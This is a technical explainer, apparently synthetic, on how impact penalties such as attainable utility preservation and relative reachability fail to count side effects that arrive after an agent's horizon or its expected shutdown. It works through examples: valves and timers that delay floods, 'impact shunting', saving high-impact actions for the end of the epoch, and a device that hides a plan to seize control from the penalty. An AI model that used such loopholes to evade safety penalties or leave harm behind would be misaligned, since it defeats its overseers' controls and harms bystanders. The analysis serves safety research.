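# Side effects timed to occur after an AI agent's horizon or shutdown

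## What an impact penalty is and how far ahead it looks

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond what its task requires. Suppose an agent with this penalty drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still falling and intact, so comparing the world one step ahead shows no damage. By the time the vase hits the pavement, it will break whatever the agent does, so the breakage counts as part of what happens by default. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives this example.

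The broken vase is a delayed effect, a consequence that appears some steps after the action that caused it. Every impact penalty covers some span of future time, and many measure harm by what the agent itself could still achieve, which falls to zero once someone switches the agent off. A delayed effect that arrives after that span, or after the agent has stopped, is a late effect, and the agent can receive little or no penalty for it.

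Designers use impact penalties because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. A rule against breaking vases would still leave lamps and other objects unprotected.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most work on impact penalties borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines the basic terms. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. An episode is a sequence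 of these steps, such as a game or a trip through a maze. It ends in a terminal state, and then the environment resets.

The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of its future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives each later step less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps after the next one counts for about 37 percent as much. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Each reward function has its own Q-values, and impact penalties rely heavily on this. The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one step.

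### The general form, and what to compare the world with

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea down as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the measure of impact and μ sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. They wanted u to have an upper bound, with scores near the top fairly easy to get, and R to have none. Otherwise an agent could pay for an enormous impact with an enormous task score.

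Later proposals mostly subtract the penalty at every step but keep the same structure, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in their review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They also warn that the penalty's weight is hard to set. If it is too small, the penalty does not prevent much, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in small steps may go directly from an idle agent to a harmful one.

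R also needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare the actual one with. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. A simpler choice is the state in which the agent started, but this fails when the world changes by itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small grid world with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it is irreversible.

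The initial baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. It solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under most penalties with the initial baseline, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

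Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts, so the penalty gives it no reason to undo anything afterwards. But the baseline includes the results of the agent's earlier actions, so the penalty can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it does break, it is broken in the baseline too. The paper addresses this with an inaction rollout, a simulation of how the world develops if the agent does nothing from a given state on.

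### Two penalties that measure what the agent can still achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the penalty that Turner and colleagues proposed. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the task and serve only as measuring sticks. The attainable utility of a goal is the most the agent could still achieve on it from its present position. Alexander Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* explains the idea with money: the measure is not how many dollars someone has but how many more they could get within, say, a year if they acted as well as possible. An action has a large impact if it changes many of these prospects:

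PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The sums run over the auxiliary goals, Qᵢ is the Q-value for goal i, and r is the task reward. Dividing by the scale term expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could achieve after a no-op, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. The weight λ has the same role as μ. The penalty uses the absolute value so that it applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that change.

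The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, 30 by default, and found that five were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) dropped the scale term, averaged over the goals instead of summing, and moved to SafeLife, a much larger set of environments built on Conway's Game of Life. On a task with random disturbances, an AUP agent with a single auxiliary goal earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39 percent of the side effects. On an easier task without those disturbances, side effects fell further, to about 28 percent. AUP did less well on the other two tasks, and on one of them it removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

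Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, asks how many states of the world have become harder to get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

Reach(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the expected value, the maximum runs over everything the agent might do, and γᵣ is a discount factor just for this purpose. A state next door scores close to 1 and a state out of reach scores 0. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline, the penalty is the average loss over all states x:

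d(s; s′) = average over x of max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

The penalty counts only losses of reachability, although the designer can use the absolute value to count gains too. Averaging over states makes the penalty larger when more states become unreachable, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. A simple test of whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same result for both. With γᵣ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can ever reach a state, however long it takes.

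Because Q-values and reachability are forecasts, both penalties account for more of the future than a one-step comparison suggests. If nothing can catch a falling vase, every auxiliary goal that needs the vase loses value as soon as it is dropped, and AUP penalizes the drop immediately. When the vase is put on the conveyor belt, the Q-value for a vase-related goal hardly changes, because an agent pursuing that goal would take the vase off at the next step. But the actual agent is not pursuing that goal, and the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues note more generally that when an action is compared with a single no-op, the penalty is too small if the best policy for an auxiliary goal would intervene at the next step.

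Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the two penalties in one notation, as weighted sums of changes in value. They call both penalties indexical, meaning that they measure what the agent itself can bring about. Damage to the world counts only if it changes what the agent can bring about, and an agent that is off can bring about nothing. In Turner's 2018 essay, attainable utility is always zero after shutdown.

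In the *Conservative Agency* experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode. All the auxiliary Q-values then went to zero, so the penalty equaled the scale term. This made the net reward for finishing the task 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### Task horizon, penalty window and expected lifetime

Three different spans of time are at work in these formulas, and it is easy to run them together.

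The task horizon is the span over which the agent's own task reward counts. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or move to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every step. If the episode lasts T steps, the best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and move at the last one. The paper reports similar behavior in a simulated one-legged hopper, which learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out and so gained a little distance. It would have fallen a moment later, but the episode would already have ended, so the fall didn't affect its reward.

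Designers often cut training episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience, so a time limit in training is not always a task horizon. When Pardo and colleagues let the learner estimate the value of what would have come after the cut, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

The penalty window is the span of future time that the impact penalty covers. In Turner's 2018 essay, it is an explicit number of steps. The two formulas above give later effects less weight, through the discount factor in the auxiliary Q-values or γᵣ in reachability, so their windows have no exact cutoff. Naiff and Goel consider the window's length an unsolved problem, because an agent that plans within any fixed window can still cause harm after it.

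The scoring of experiments can also cover a limited period. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of the episode with the pattern that would have formed without the agent. If a disturbance had only begun to spread by then, the score included only the spread up to that point.

An agent's expected lifetime is how long it believes it will keep running before its episode ends or someone shuts it down. This belief depends on what the agent can observe. Pardo and colleagues trained two agents to balance a pendulum under the same time limit. The agent that could see the remaining time learned that its expected return shrank as the end approached, while the agent without a clock learned roughly the same expected return for every moment.

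Discounting and expected lifetime are hard to tell apart from an agent's Q-values alone. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step, an interpretation that goes back to Sutton and Barto. An agent that has a discount factor of 0.996 and expects to run forever computes the same values as an agent that does not discount but expects a 0.4 percent chance of ending at every step, or an average life of 250 steps. A small Q-value for a distant effect may therefore mean either that the designer chose to discount it or that the agent does not expect to still be running when it occurs.

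| | Task horizon | Penalty window | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = u − μR | In u | In R, however the designer defines it | Only if R depends on the agent's own future |
| AUP | In the task reward and its discounting | In the discount factor of the auxiliary Q-values | In the auxiliary Q-values, which are zero after the end |
| Relative reachability | In the task reward and its discounting | In γᵣ | In reachability, if the agent's model includes its own end |

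None of the formulas has a symbol for expected lifetime. It affects the penalty through the way the agent learns or computes its values, so its effect can depend on a detail of the code. If the learner treats a time limit as a real ending, the limit lowers the auxiliary Q-values. If it extends the estimates past the limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks without a natural end, the penalty is calculated as though the agent would keep running. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from the shortest paths through transitions the agent had seen. Unless the state includes a clock, that method can count a state as reachable even when the path to it is longer than an episode.

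The *Conservative Agency* experiments used different time horizons for planning, the penalty and the episode. The planning agents looked nine steps ahead. To compute the penalty, they simulated the world up to the ninth step and then used auxiliary Q-values with a discount factor of 0.996. That discount factor on its own gives weight to effects hundreds of steps away. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the agents could not observe the step count.

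### The robot and the valve

Suppose a robot has to deliver a crate. The short route is under water, but the robot can drain it by opening a valve, which earns a return of 1.0. It can also leave the valve alone and take the long route, for a return of 0.9. Once opened, the valve can't be closed, and the water floods a storeroom k steps later.

The designer has given the robot an AUP penalty with λ = 0.5. Each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the storeroom is dry and the robot is running, and 0 otherwise. Opening the valve can only lower these values, and it lowers all of them equally, so PENALTY divided by SCALE is the share of auxiliary value that the robot loses, L. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for this loss once, at the step when it opens the valve. The long route doesn't affect the storeroom and incurs no penalty.

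The robot therefore compares 1.0 − 0.5L with 0.9 and opens the valve if L is below 0.2. L depends on the delay k, the discount factor in the auxiliary Q-values, and how long the robot expects to keep running. The deadline for the crate affects L only if the robot expects someone to switch it off on delivery.

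## How the penalty changes with the agent's beliefs about its end

The calculation below uses the AUP formula to show how L, the robot's loss from opening the valve, changes with the robot's expected lifetime. It is not an experimental result, and it assumes that the robot can't prevent its own shutdown.

### A known number of steps left

Suppose the robot knows that it has h steps left, and leave discounting aside for the moment. After a no-op, an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal could keep the storeroom dry to the end and collect a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of h. If the robot opens the valve, the storeroom stays dry for only k steps, so the total is k. Every goal loses h − k out of h, and the number of goals cancels:

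L = (h − k) / h if k < h

L = 0 if k ≥ h

L is therefore the fraction of the robot's remaining life that comes after the flood. As before, the robot opens the valve if L is below 0.2.

| Steps left (h) | Steps until the flood (k) | Share lost (L) | Return with the valve open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Long route |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Opens the valve |
| 10 | 10 or more | 0 | 1.00 | Opens the valve |
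| 100 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.545 | Long route |

A flood nine steps in the future does the same damage to the storeroom whether the robot has 10 steps left or 100. The robot takes the long route to avoid the flood when it has 100 steps left, but opens the valve when it has 10. The choice changes between 12 steps (L = 0.25) and 11 steps (L ≈ 0.18). Because h shrinks as the robot runs, the penalty for causing the same flood also shrinks, so a robot that can choose when to open the valve has a reason to wait.

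The robot takes the long route if λL is more than 0.1, so at L = 0.1 the designer needs a λ above 1. If the flood arrives after the robot's last step, L is zero and no value of λ makes the robot take the long route.

The assumption that the robot can't prevent its shutdown matters because Q-values assume the best possible actions. If the robot could disable its off-switch at the next step, the auxiliary Q-values would include the extra running time, and h would be the time the robot could last, not the time it will last. So with a one-step comparison, a belief in shutdown lowers the AUP penalty only if the agent thinks it couldn't avoid the shutdown by trying. Examples of such shutdowns are a time limit on the episode and a person cutting the power from another room.

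How the learner treats the time limit on a training episode can change the robot's decision, even when the valve, the water and the reward functions stay the same. The experiments of Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 and a limit of 20 steps. Suppose that, with these settings, the robot can see the clock and opening the valve at the start would cause a flood 17 steps later. If the learner treats the limit as a real ending, L is about 0.14 and the robot opens the valve. If the learner extends its estimates past the limit, L is about 0.93 and the robot takes the long route.

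### A chance of shutdown at every step

An agent rarely knows its last step in advance. Suppose instead that the robot expects a chance q of shutdown at every step, and bring back the discount factor γ. A reward one step later then counts for γ(1 − q) as much, because the designer discounts it and because the robot may no longer be running. Call this product β. The value of an auxiliary goal after a no-op is

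1 + β + β² + … = 1 / (1 − β)

Opening the valve removes every term from βᵏ onwards, and those terms add up to βᵏ / (1 − β). Dividing the loss by the total gives

L = βᵏ = (γ(1 − q))ᵏ

With γ = 0.996 and a flood 50 steps away, a shutdown chance of 0.1 percent per step gives L ≈ 0.78, and the robot takes the long route. A chance of 5 percent per step gives L ≈ 0.06, and the robot opens the valve. It switches from the long route to the valve at a chance of about 2.8 percent per step, or an average remaining life of 36 steps. The robot therefore opens the valve once it considers shutdown before the flood likely enough, even if it isn't certain.

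Both formulas for L are cases of a more general one. If S(t) is the chance that the robot is still running t steps from now, then

L = Σₜ≥ₖ γᵗS(t) / Σₜ≥₀ γᵗS(t)

L is the share of the robot's discounted expected running time that comes after the flood. S(t) can represent any belief about shutdown, including a belief that the risk is low now and will jump when the task is done.

A robot may also be unsure how high the risk is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives ordinary discounting from a constant risk known to the agent, then relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the risk. In the valve example, this uncertainty helps the designer. Suppose the robot considers shutdown chances of 0.001 and 0.05 equally likely. The midpoint of the two values of L is 0.42, but the general formula gives 0.72. The robot would run for longer if the risk were low, so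 that possibility contributes most of the auxiliary value and dominates the average. The robot opens the valve only if it is about 98 percent sure that the risk is the higher one.

The risk of shutdown can also depend on what the agent does. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this with a discount factor and a separate probability of continuing, which varies with the state and the action. Suppose an action does no damage but annoys the staff, permanently raising the chance of shutdown from 0.001 to 0.002 per step. In the AUP formula, the robot's auxiliary value immediately falls by about 17 percent, roughly as much as it would for a flood 358 steps away. The penalty is therefore very sensitive to changes in the robot's own chance of continuing, even when it barely responds to a disaster that comes late.

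### What the scale term protects

Dividing by SCALE cancels out the robot's expected lifetime when the damage is immediate, because a short life lowers both the penalty and SCALE. If the storeroom floods at once, k is zero and the robot loses everything it could have gained on these goals. That loss is about 200 units per goal out of 200 at a shutdown chance of 0.001, and about 19 out of 19 at a chance of 0.05, so L is 1 in both cases.

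For a flood 50 steps away, raising the chance of shutdown from 0.001 to 0.05 reduces SCALE by a factor of about 11, but it reduces the loss from 156 units to 1.2, a factor of about 133. The loss falls more because it includes only the steps after the flood, while SCALE also includes the steps before it, which the robot will probably reach. To correct for this, the designer would have to divide by the value of the later steps alone, which would require knowing when each side effect arrives.

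Without a scale term, as in the SafeLife version of AUP, even the penalty for immediate damage depends on how long the agent expects to run. If a designer used that version in the robot and chose λ for an agent that expects a long life, the penalty for an immediate flood would be 200 units. With the same λ, the penalty would be less than a tenth as large for an agent that expects to be shut off soon.

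Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor in their experiments, which provides some indirect evidence on short lifetimes because the discount factor enters the formula in the same way as the chance of continuing. With a low discount factor, the agents were penalized substantially just for moving. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to states, so when only the next few steps counted, moving to a neighboring cell changed the Q-values a lot. In the environment where the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best. Higher values worked less well because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

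If a high risk of shutdown has the same effect, an agent that expects to be shut down soon will hesitate over harmless steps while ignoring late damage. A designer who watched it move cautiously around a room could easily overestimate how safe it is.

### When finishing the task ends the episode

In these experiments, the agent also brought about its own end by succeeding, which left it with a net reward of 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67.

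The agent incurs this penalty for ending the episode, whatever it leaves behind. Suppose the robot ends the episode by putting down the crate, and the crate lands on a lever that floods the storeroom an hour later. This action removes all auxiliary value with or without the lever, so L is already 1 and the flood can't raise it. The penalty is the same whether the robot puts the crate on the lever or on the floor.

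An ending like this also limits how far the designer can raise λ. If delivery ends the episode, the robot incurs an extra penalty of λ on either route. The long route then earns 0.9 − λ, so the robot will do nothing unless λ is below 0.9. To keep the valve shut, λL still has to be above 0.1. Both conditions can hold only if L is more than about 0.11. With 10 steps left and a flood nine steps away, L is 0.1, so no value of λ makes the robot deliver the crate and leave the valve alone.

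### Certain shutdown in the 2018 version

Turner's earlier version of AUP, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, has a separate mechanism for an agent that expects to be off. This version is much larger in scale than the later experiments, since its auxiliary goals are all computable utility functions, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Each function scores a sequence of actions and observations from 0 to 1. The agent plans within a fixed period called an epoch, which should be far longer than any plan the designer wants it to make; Turner suggests 100 years.

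Turner defines two penalties for each action in a plan. For the long-term penalty, the agent imagines taking the action and then doing nothing until the end of the epoch. It works out how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal from there, and compares this with how well it could do so if it did nothing from the current step on. For the immediate penalty, it makes the same comparison starting from the next step. The action's penalty is the larger of the two.

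The agent then needs a unit for these numbers. Turner's unit, ImpactUnit, is the penalty for a small reference action, such as using a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent maximizes

task utility − Σ Penalty / (N · ImpactUnit)

where the sum runs over the actions in the plan and N is the number of such units the designer allows. Task utility is never more than 1, and doing nothing has no penalty. An action with a scaled penalty above 1 is therefore always worse than doing nothing, and the agent will never take it.

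After shutdown, the agent receives no more observations, and every utility function scores an empty record as 0. If the agent is certain that it will be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does, every long-term comparison is between 0 and 0, so the long-term penalty is 0 for every action, however destructive.

Turner's Lemma 3 covers this case. The reference action's long-term penalty is also zero, which Turner treats as a warning sign. Whenever the immediate or the long-term version of ImpactUnit is zero, every action except the no-op receives a scaled penalty of 1.01, just enough to make doing nothing the best choice. Turner adds that the agent could signal when it has entered this mode so that people can take it offline.

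### Almost certain shutdown

The failsafe depends on a value of exactly zero. To see what happens at 99 percent, imagine a valve that the robot could close again at the next step but won't. An agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would close it immediately, so the immediate penalty is small. The long-term penalty has to account for the flood, because it is calculated as if the robot does nothing after opening the valve.

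Suppose the scaled long-term penalty would be 20 if the robot were sure to keep running. If it expects shutdown with probability p, whatever it does, it can lose auxiliary value only in the remaining cases. The long-term penalty is then (1 − p) times as large. ImpactUnit doesn't shrink with it, because Turner calculates the unit from the immediate penalty. For a plan with a task utility of 1, and setting the small immediate penalty aside, this gives:

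| Chance of shutdown before the end of the epoch | Scaled penalty for opening the valve | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Does nothing |
| 90% | 2 | Does nothing |
| 99% | 0.2 | Opens the valve |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | Opens the valve |
| 100% | 1.01, from the failsafe | Does nothing |

The failsafe doesn't trigger when the agent is 99 percent certain it will be shut down, because the long-term version of ImpactUnit is then a hundredth of its normal size, not zero. The penalty weakens as shutdown becomes more likely, then jumps back up at complete certainty. An agent that learns from experience will seldom be completely certain that it will be off by some date, so I don't expect the failsafe to apply often.

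How much this matters depends on the size of the harm. If an action's scaled penalty is X before any allowance for shutdown, the penalty stays above the limit of 1 until the agent's estimated chance of shutdown exceeds 1 − 1/X. For the valve, with X = 20, that threshold is 95 percent. For an action with the impact of a million paperclips, it is 99.9999 percent. One paperclip is a very small unit, so an agent that is 99 percent sure of shutdown would probably not be free to do anything catastrophic. Medium-sized harm is more likely.

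Turner foresaw part of the problem. The agent uses the smallest non-zero value of ImpactUnit it has ever calculated, partly so that odd beliefs about shutdown can't distort the scale. This helps if the unit shrinks, because an older, larger value might be out of proportion to the penalties. It doesn't help in the valve case, where the unit has stayed the same and only the long-term penalty has shrunk.

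Dividing the long-term penalty by the long-term version of the unit would be a more direct fix. Both would shrink by the same factor, so the scaled penalty would stay at 20 until the chance of shutdown reached 100 percent, when the failsafe would apply. But Turner used the immediate version because making a paperclip might slightly change the chance that people shut the agent down, and a long-term unit would include that change as well as the energy used to make the paperclip.

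Turner expected nearly every action to slightly change the agent's chance of being shut down, and speculated that the resulting penalty would keep the agent from doing things people disapprove of. In the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a reader objected that such an agent might be unable to do anything useful, because almost any action could make people slightly more likely to turn it off. Turner later wrote there that a reformulated long-term penalty seemed to remove the noise from these small changes.

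For late damage, disapproval adds little to the penalty once the agent is nearly certain it will be shut down. If it puts the chance of shutdown at 99 percent, angry people can remove at most the remaining 1 percent chance that it keeps running.

### What the immediate penalty still catches

When the long-term penalty has nearly vanished, only the immediate penalty remains. It covers anything that changes what the agent could achieve from the next step on, even if the change has faded by the end of the epoch. Turner gives the example of a temporary self-improvement. Acquiring money, computing power or control over people would also count, since each helps with many goals right away.

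Another reader tested this with an agent that expects people to shut it down in 100 steps. The agent seizes control now and sets an irreversible timer that will switch it off at step 100. The long-term penalty compares two agents that are both off, so it is zero. Turner replied that an agent certain of its shutdown would do nothing because of the failsafe, and that seizing control would incur a large immediate penalty in any case. The first reply fails if the agent is only 99 percent certain of its shutdown. The second still holds, because an agent in control for 100 steps can do much more for almost any goal than one that isn't.

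The immediate penalty misses the valve that the robot could close but won't, for the same reason that a one-step comparison misses a vase on a conveyor belt. It also misses a flood that comes after a shutdown the robot can't avoid, because by then the flood can't reduce the robot's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal.

Another case from the comments involves a plan to seize control in 100 steps. Normally, the agent would incur a penalty for each step, because pausing instead would leave it one step further from control. To avoid this, the agent first builds a device that watches it and sets it back one step if it completes the 100 steps without pausing. The plan now takes 101 steps whether the agent pauses once or not at all, so at each step, acting and pausing leave it equally far from control, and the immediate penalty for acting is close to zero. The long-term penalty should still reflect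 the agent's eventual control, but only to the extent that the agent expects to be running at the end of the epoch.

Some later penalties depend much less on how long the agent will run. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the full state of the world. Its single-step penalty is the average change in expected auxiliary utility from the agent's beliefs before acting to its prediction for one step later. These utilities score the state itself, not what the agent could still achieve from it, so the calculation doesn't use the agent's expected lifetime. Nothing in the definition sets the utilities to zero when the agent is off.

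The drawback is that the comparison covers only one step. If an auxiliary utility measures whether the storeroom is dry, the robot incurs no penalty for opening the valve when the flood takes two steps to arrive, even if it expects to run forever. The designer could add a utility for keeping the valve shut, but only after identifying the valve as a risk.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also builds on AUP. It allows any scoring function in place of Q-values and replaces the fixed λ with a weight that adjusts during operation. Whether the agent's beliefs about shutdown change the penalty then depends on the designer's choice of scoring function. A designer could also keep the Q-values and calculate them as if the agent would keep running, even if it expects to be shut down.

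### The off-switch and the damage afterwards

The same beliefs that weaken the penalty on late damage can make an agent very reluctant to touch its off-switch. Turner's example is a grid with three squares in a row and a person who can shut the agent down. There are three auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. Each has a value of 1 if the agent can reach that square and 0 if the agent is off. N is 1 and ImpactUnit is 0.5.

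Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that the person will try to shut it down. If it disables the off-switch, all three goals go from 0 to 1 in those 95 percent of cases. The penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, which is well above the limit of 1. If the agent switches itself off instead, it loses all three goals, but only in the 5 percent of cases where it would have stayed on, so the scaled penalty is 0.1. The agent therefore has good reason not to disable the off-switch and a slight reason not to switch itself off.

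The penalty also changes with the agent's beliefs. In another version, the agent initially thinks shutdown has only a 0.1 percent chance of happening, so the penalty for disabling the switch is almost zero (0.002 after scaling). Then it sees the person getting ready to use the switch and becomes nearly certain that it will be shut down. The penalty for preventing shutdown rises to about 1.9, and the agent does nothing.

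If the agent believes it will be shut down with probability p, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 2p. The agent gains from disabling the switch only if the person would otherwise have shut it down, so its expected gain is at most p. The penalty is therefore always at least twice the gain, even when p is less than one half and the penalty falls below 1.

This protection doesn't extend to late damage. Suppose the grid also has a button that immediately raises the agent's task utility by 0.3 but makes all three squares unusable after the time the agent expects to be shut down. At a 95 percent chance of shutdown, the squares affect the penalty only in the other 5 percent of cases, so the scaled penalty for pressing the button is at most 0.1. The gain of 0.3 comes before the shutdown, so it doesn't depend on how likely the shutdown is. Because the gain exceeds the penalty, the agent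 presses the button and then lets the person turn it off.

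## Why an effect comes to fall after the end, and what carries it there

The robot gets no reward for flooding the storeroom. It opens the valve because the short route earns more, and when the flood comes late enough, the penalty is too small to cancel the difference. An agent that is rewarded for the effect itself could have a stronger reason to delay it. Whether it does depends mainly on whether its task horizon extends past the penalty window.

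### When delay is worth it to the agent

Suppose the robot has 10 steps left and opening the valve would flood the storeroom 2 steps later. The penalty would reduce the return to 0.6, so the robot takes the long route for 0.9. Now add a second valve that drains the route just as quickly but sends the water through a long pipe, so the storeroom floods after 12 steps. The robot will have stopped by then and avoids the penalty, so it opens this valve for the full return of 1.0.

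The robot can choose this plan without preferring delay, because it calculates the return for each plan and picks the highest. If the valve on the long pipe is harder to reach, the robot will give up as much as 0.1 of return to reach it. Beyond that, the long route is better.

Now suppose the reward comes from the flood. The robot earns 1 when water reaches a tank behind the storeroom, and the water can't get there without flooding the storeroom. For simplicity, let the penalty be a flat 0.5 for any flood in the next 100 steps and nothing for a later one. Flooding the storeroom at once gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The robot could also fit the valve with a timer that opens it after 101 steps. This avoids the penalty but delays the reward, which is then worth about 0.67 at the start with a discount factor of 0.996. The timer plan is better by 0.17, so the robot would give up almost that much reward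 to build the timer.

This works only if the robot's task horizon is longer than 101 steps. If its reward stops counting at step 100, the delayed flood earns nothing, so the robot floods the storeroom immediately. Heavy discounting has nearly the same effect, because at a discount factor of 0.9 the delayed reward is worth about 0.00002.

A heavier penalty makes the timer more attractive to the robot. If the designer raises the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9, an immediate flood nets only 0.1, and the robot would give up as much as 0.57 to delay it. Raising the penalty without changing the window may therefore only delay the harm.

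| Task horizon | Reward from a late effect | Reason to delay | What delay costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with the penalty window, or earlier | None | To avoid the penalty on damage that its plan causes anyway | Extra work, and the whole reward if the reward depends on the effect |
| Ends after the penalty window | Counts toward the task, with no penalty | Also to collect the reward from the effect itself | Extra work, discounting, and the risk that something stops the effect first |

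In standard reinforcement learning, an agent collects reward only while it runs, so a flood after shutdown can't increase its reward, however long its horizon. An agent can benefit from such a flood only if its goal refers to the state of the world, as in "the tank is full next month", rather than to rewards or observations it will receive. Turner's 2018 agents don't have such goals, because their utility functions score only what the agents do and observe. An agent like this could still leave damage behind, but only as a by-product of something that benefited it before shutdown.

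Damage as a by-product is the broader problem because it requires only that an agent choose between plans that differ in when the damage arrives. The agent doesn't need a goal about the distant future.

### Impact shunting and waiting for the end

An agent might delay an effect on purpose. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists "impact shunting" among several strange tactics for getting around its penalty. The agent sets up something that holds an effect back until the epoch is over, or until the attainable horizon has passed too. The attainable horizon is the number of steps over which the penalty evaluates each auxiliary goal.

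Both end points matter because the long-term penalty covers a further stretch of time starting at the end of the epoch. If a flood is due soon after the epoch and the agent can't stop it, the agent's prospects are already worse when the epoch ends, and the penalty includes that loss. If the agent could still stop the flood at that point, its prospects hardly change, so delaying the flood until just after the epoch is enough to hide it. To hide a flood it can't stop, the agent would have to delay it past the attainable horizon as well.

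In Turner's design, the agent plans only for the current epoch. He argues that it therefore gains nothing by spending resources on what happens afterwards. This is a good argument that the agent wouldn't use the timer, at least if the tank would fill in the next epoch, but it doesn't apply to a robot that opens the valve on the long pipe to deliver a crate today.

An agent can get much the same result without a mechanism by acting late. Turner lists this as a flaw of his penalty, which captures less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent may hold back its high-impact actions until then. Suppose the epoch lasts 100 steps and the robot can open a valve that floods the storeroom 30 steps later. The robot could close the valve again but won't. If it opens the valve at step 10, the long-term penalty covers what happens if the robot then does nothing until step 100, so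 it includes the flood at step 40. If it opens the valve at step 71, the flood is due at step 101. The storeroom is still dry at step 100, and an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal could close the valve in time, so the long-term penalty is close to zero.

The robot loses no task utility by waiting if it only has to deliver the crate by the end of the epoch. If every step of delay lowers its task utility, it has to weigh that loss against the penalty it avoids. Someone might also switch it off while it waits. A robot that expects to be switched off soon already has a smaller penalty on late damage, but it also has less reason to wait for a distant date.

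Turner expected his unit of impact to keep working near the end of the epoch for actions that use up resources, because he calculates it from immediate effects. He was less sure it would work for actions with a delayed effect. He also considered changing the epoch, which creates other problems.

### The agent that waited for the dog

One of Turner's experiments shows an agent timing its actions around the end of its plan. In Beware of Dog, a small grid world, the agent has to reach a goal without running over a moving dog. The AUP agent stayed out of the dog's path until near the end of its plan, and then crossed.

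It did so because the long-term penalty is calculated as if the agent stood still for the rest of the plan after each action. If the agent enters the dog's path early, standing still there would lead to a collision, so the step incurs a penalty even though the agent would keep walking. Near the end, too little time remains for the imagined collision, so the same step incurs no penalty.

People predicted early on that AUP agents would avoid plans that could do damage if paused partway, even if the completed plan was harmless. This agent carried out such a plan, but only once a pause no longer counted against it.

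The valve calculation relies on the same mechanism, so Beware of Dog is some evidence that a planning agent will exploit it. But the agent's waiting did no harm, since it avoided a penalty for a collision that was never going to happen and didn't move real damage past the end. Beware of Dog is also a single hand-built grid, and the agent planned with access to the simulator, so it could find the moment when the penalty disappeared. A version of AUP that learned its values by trial and error couldn't do this because it compared only one step of waiting.

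Turner counts the result in AUP's favor because an agent that avoids positions where stopping would be dangerous is safer to switch off mid-task. That seems right for most of the plan, but not for the last few steps. If someone switched the agent off in the dog's path just before the end, the agent would still be standing there when the dog arrived.

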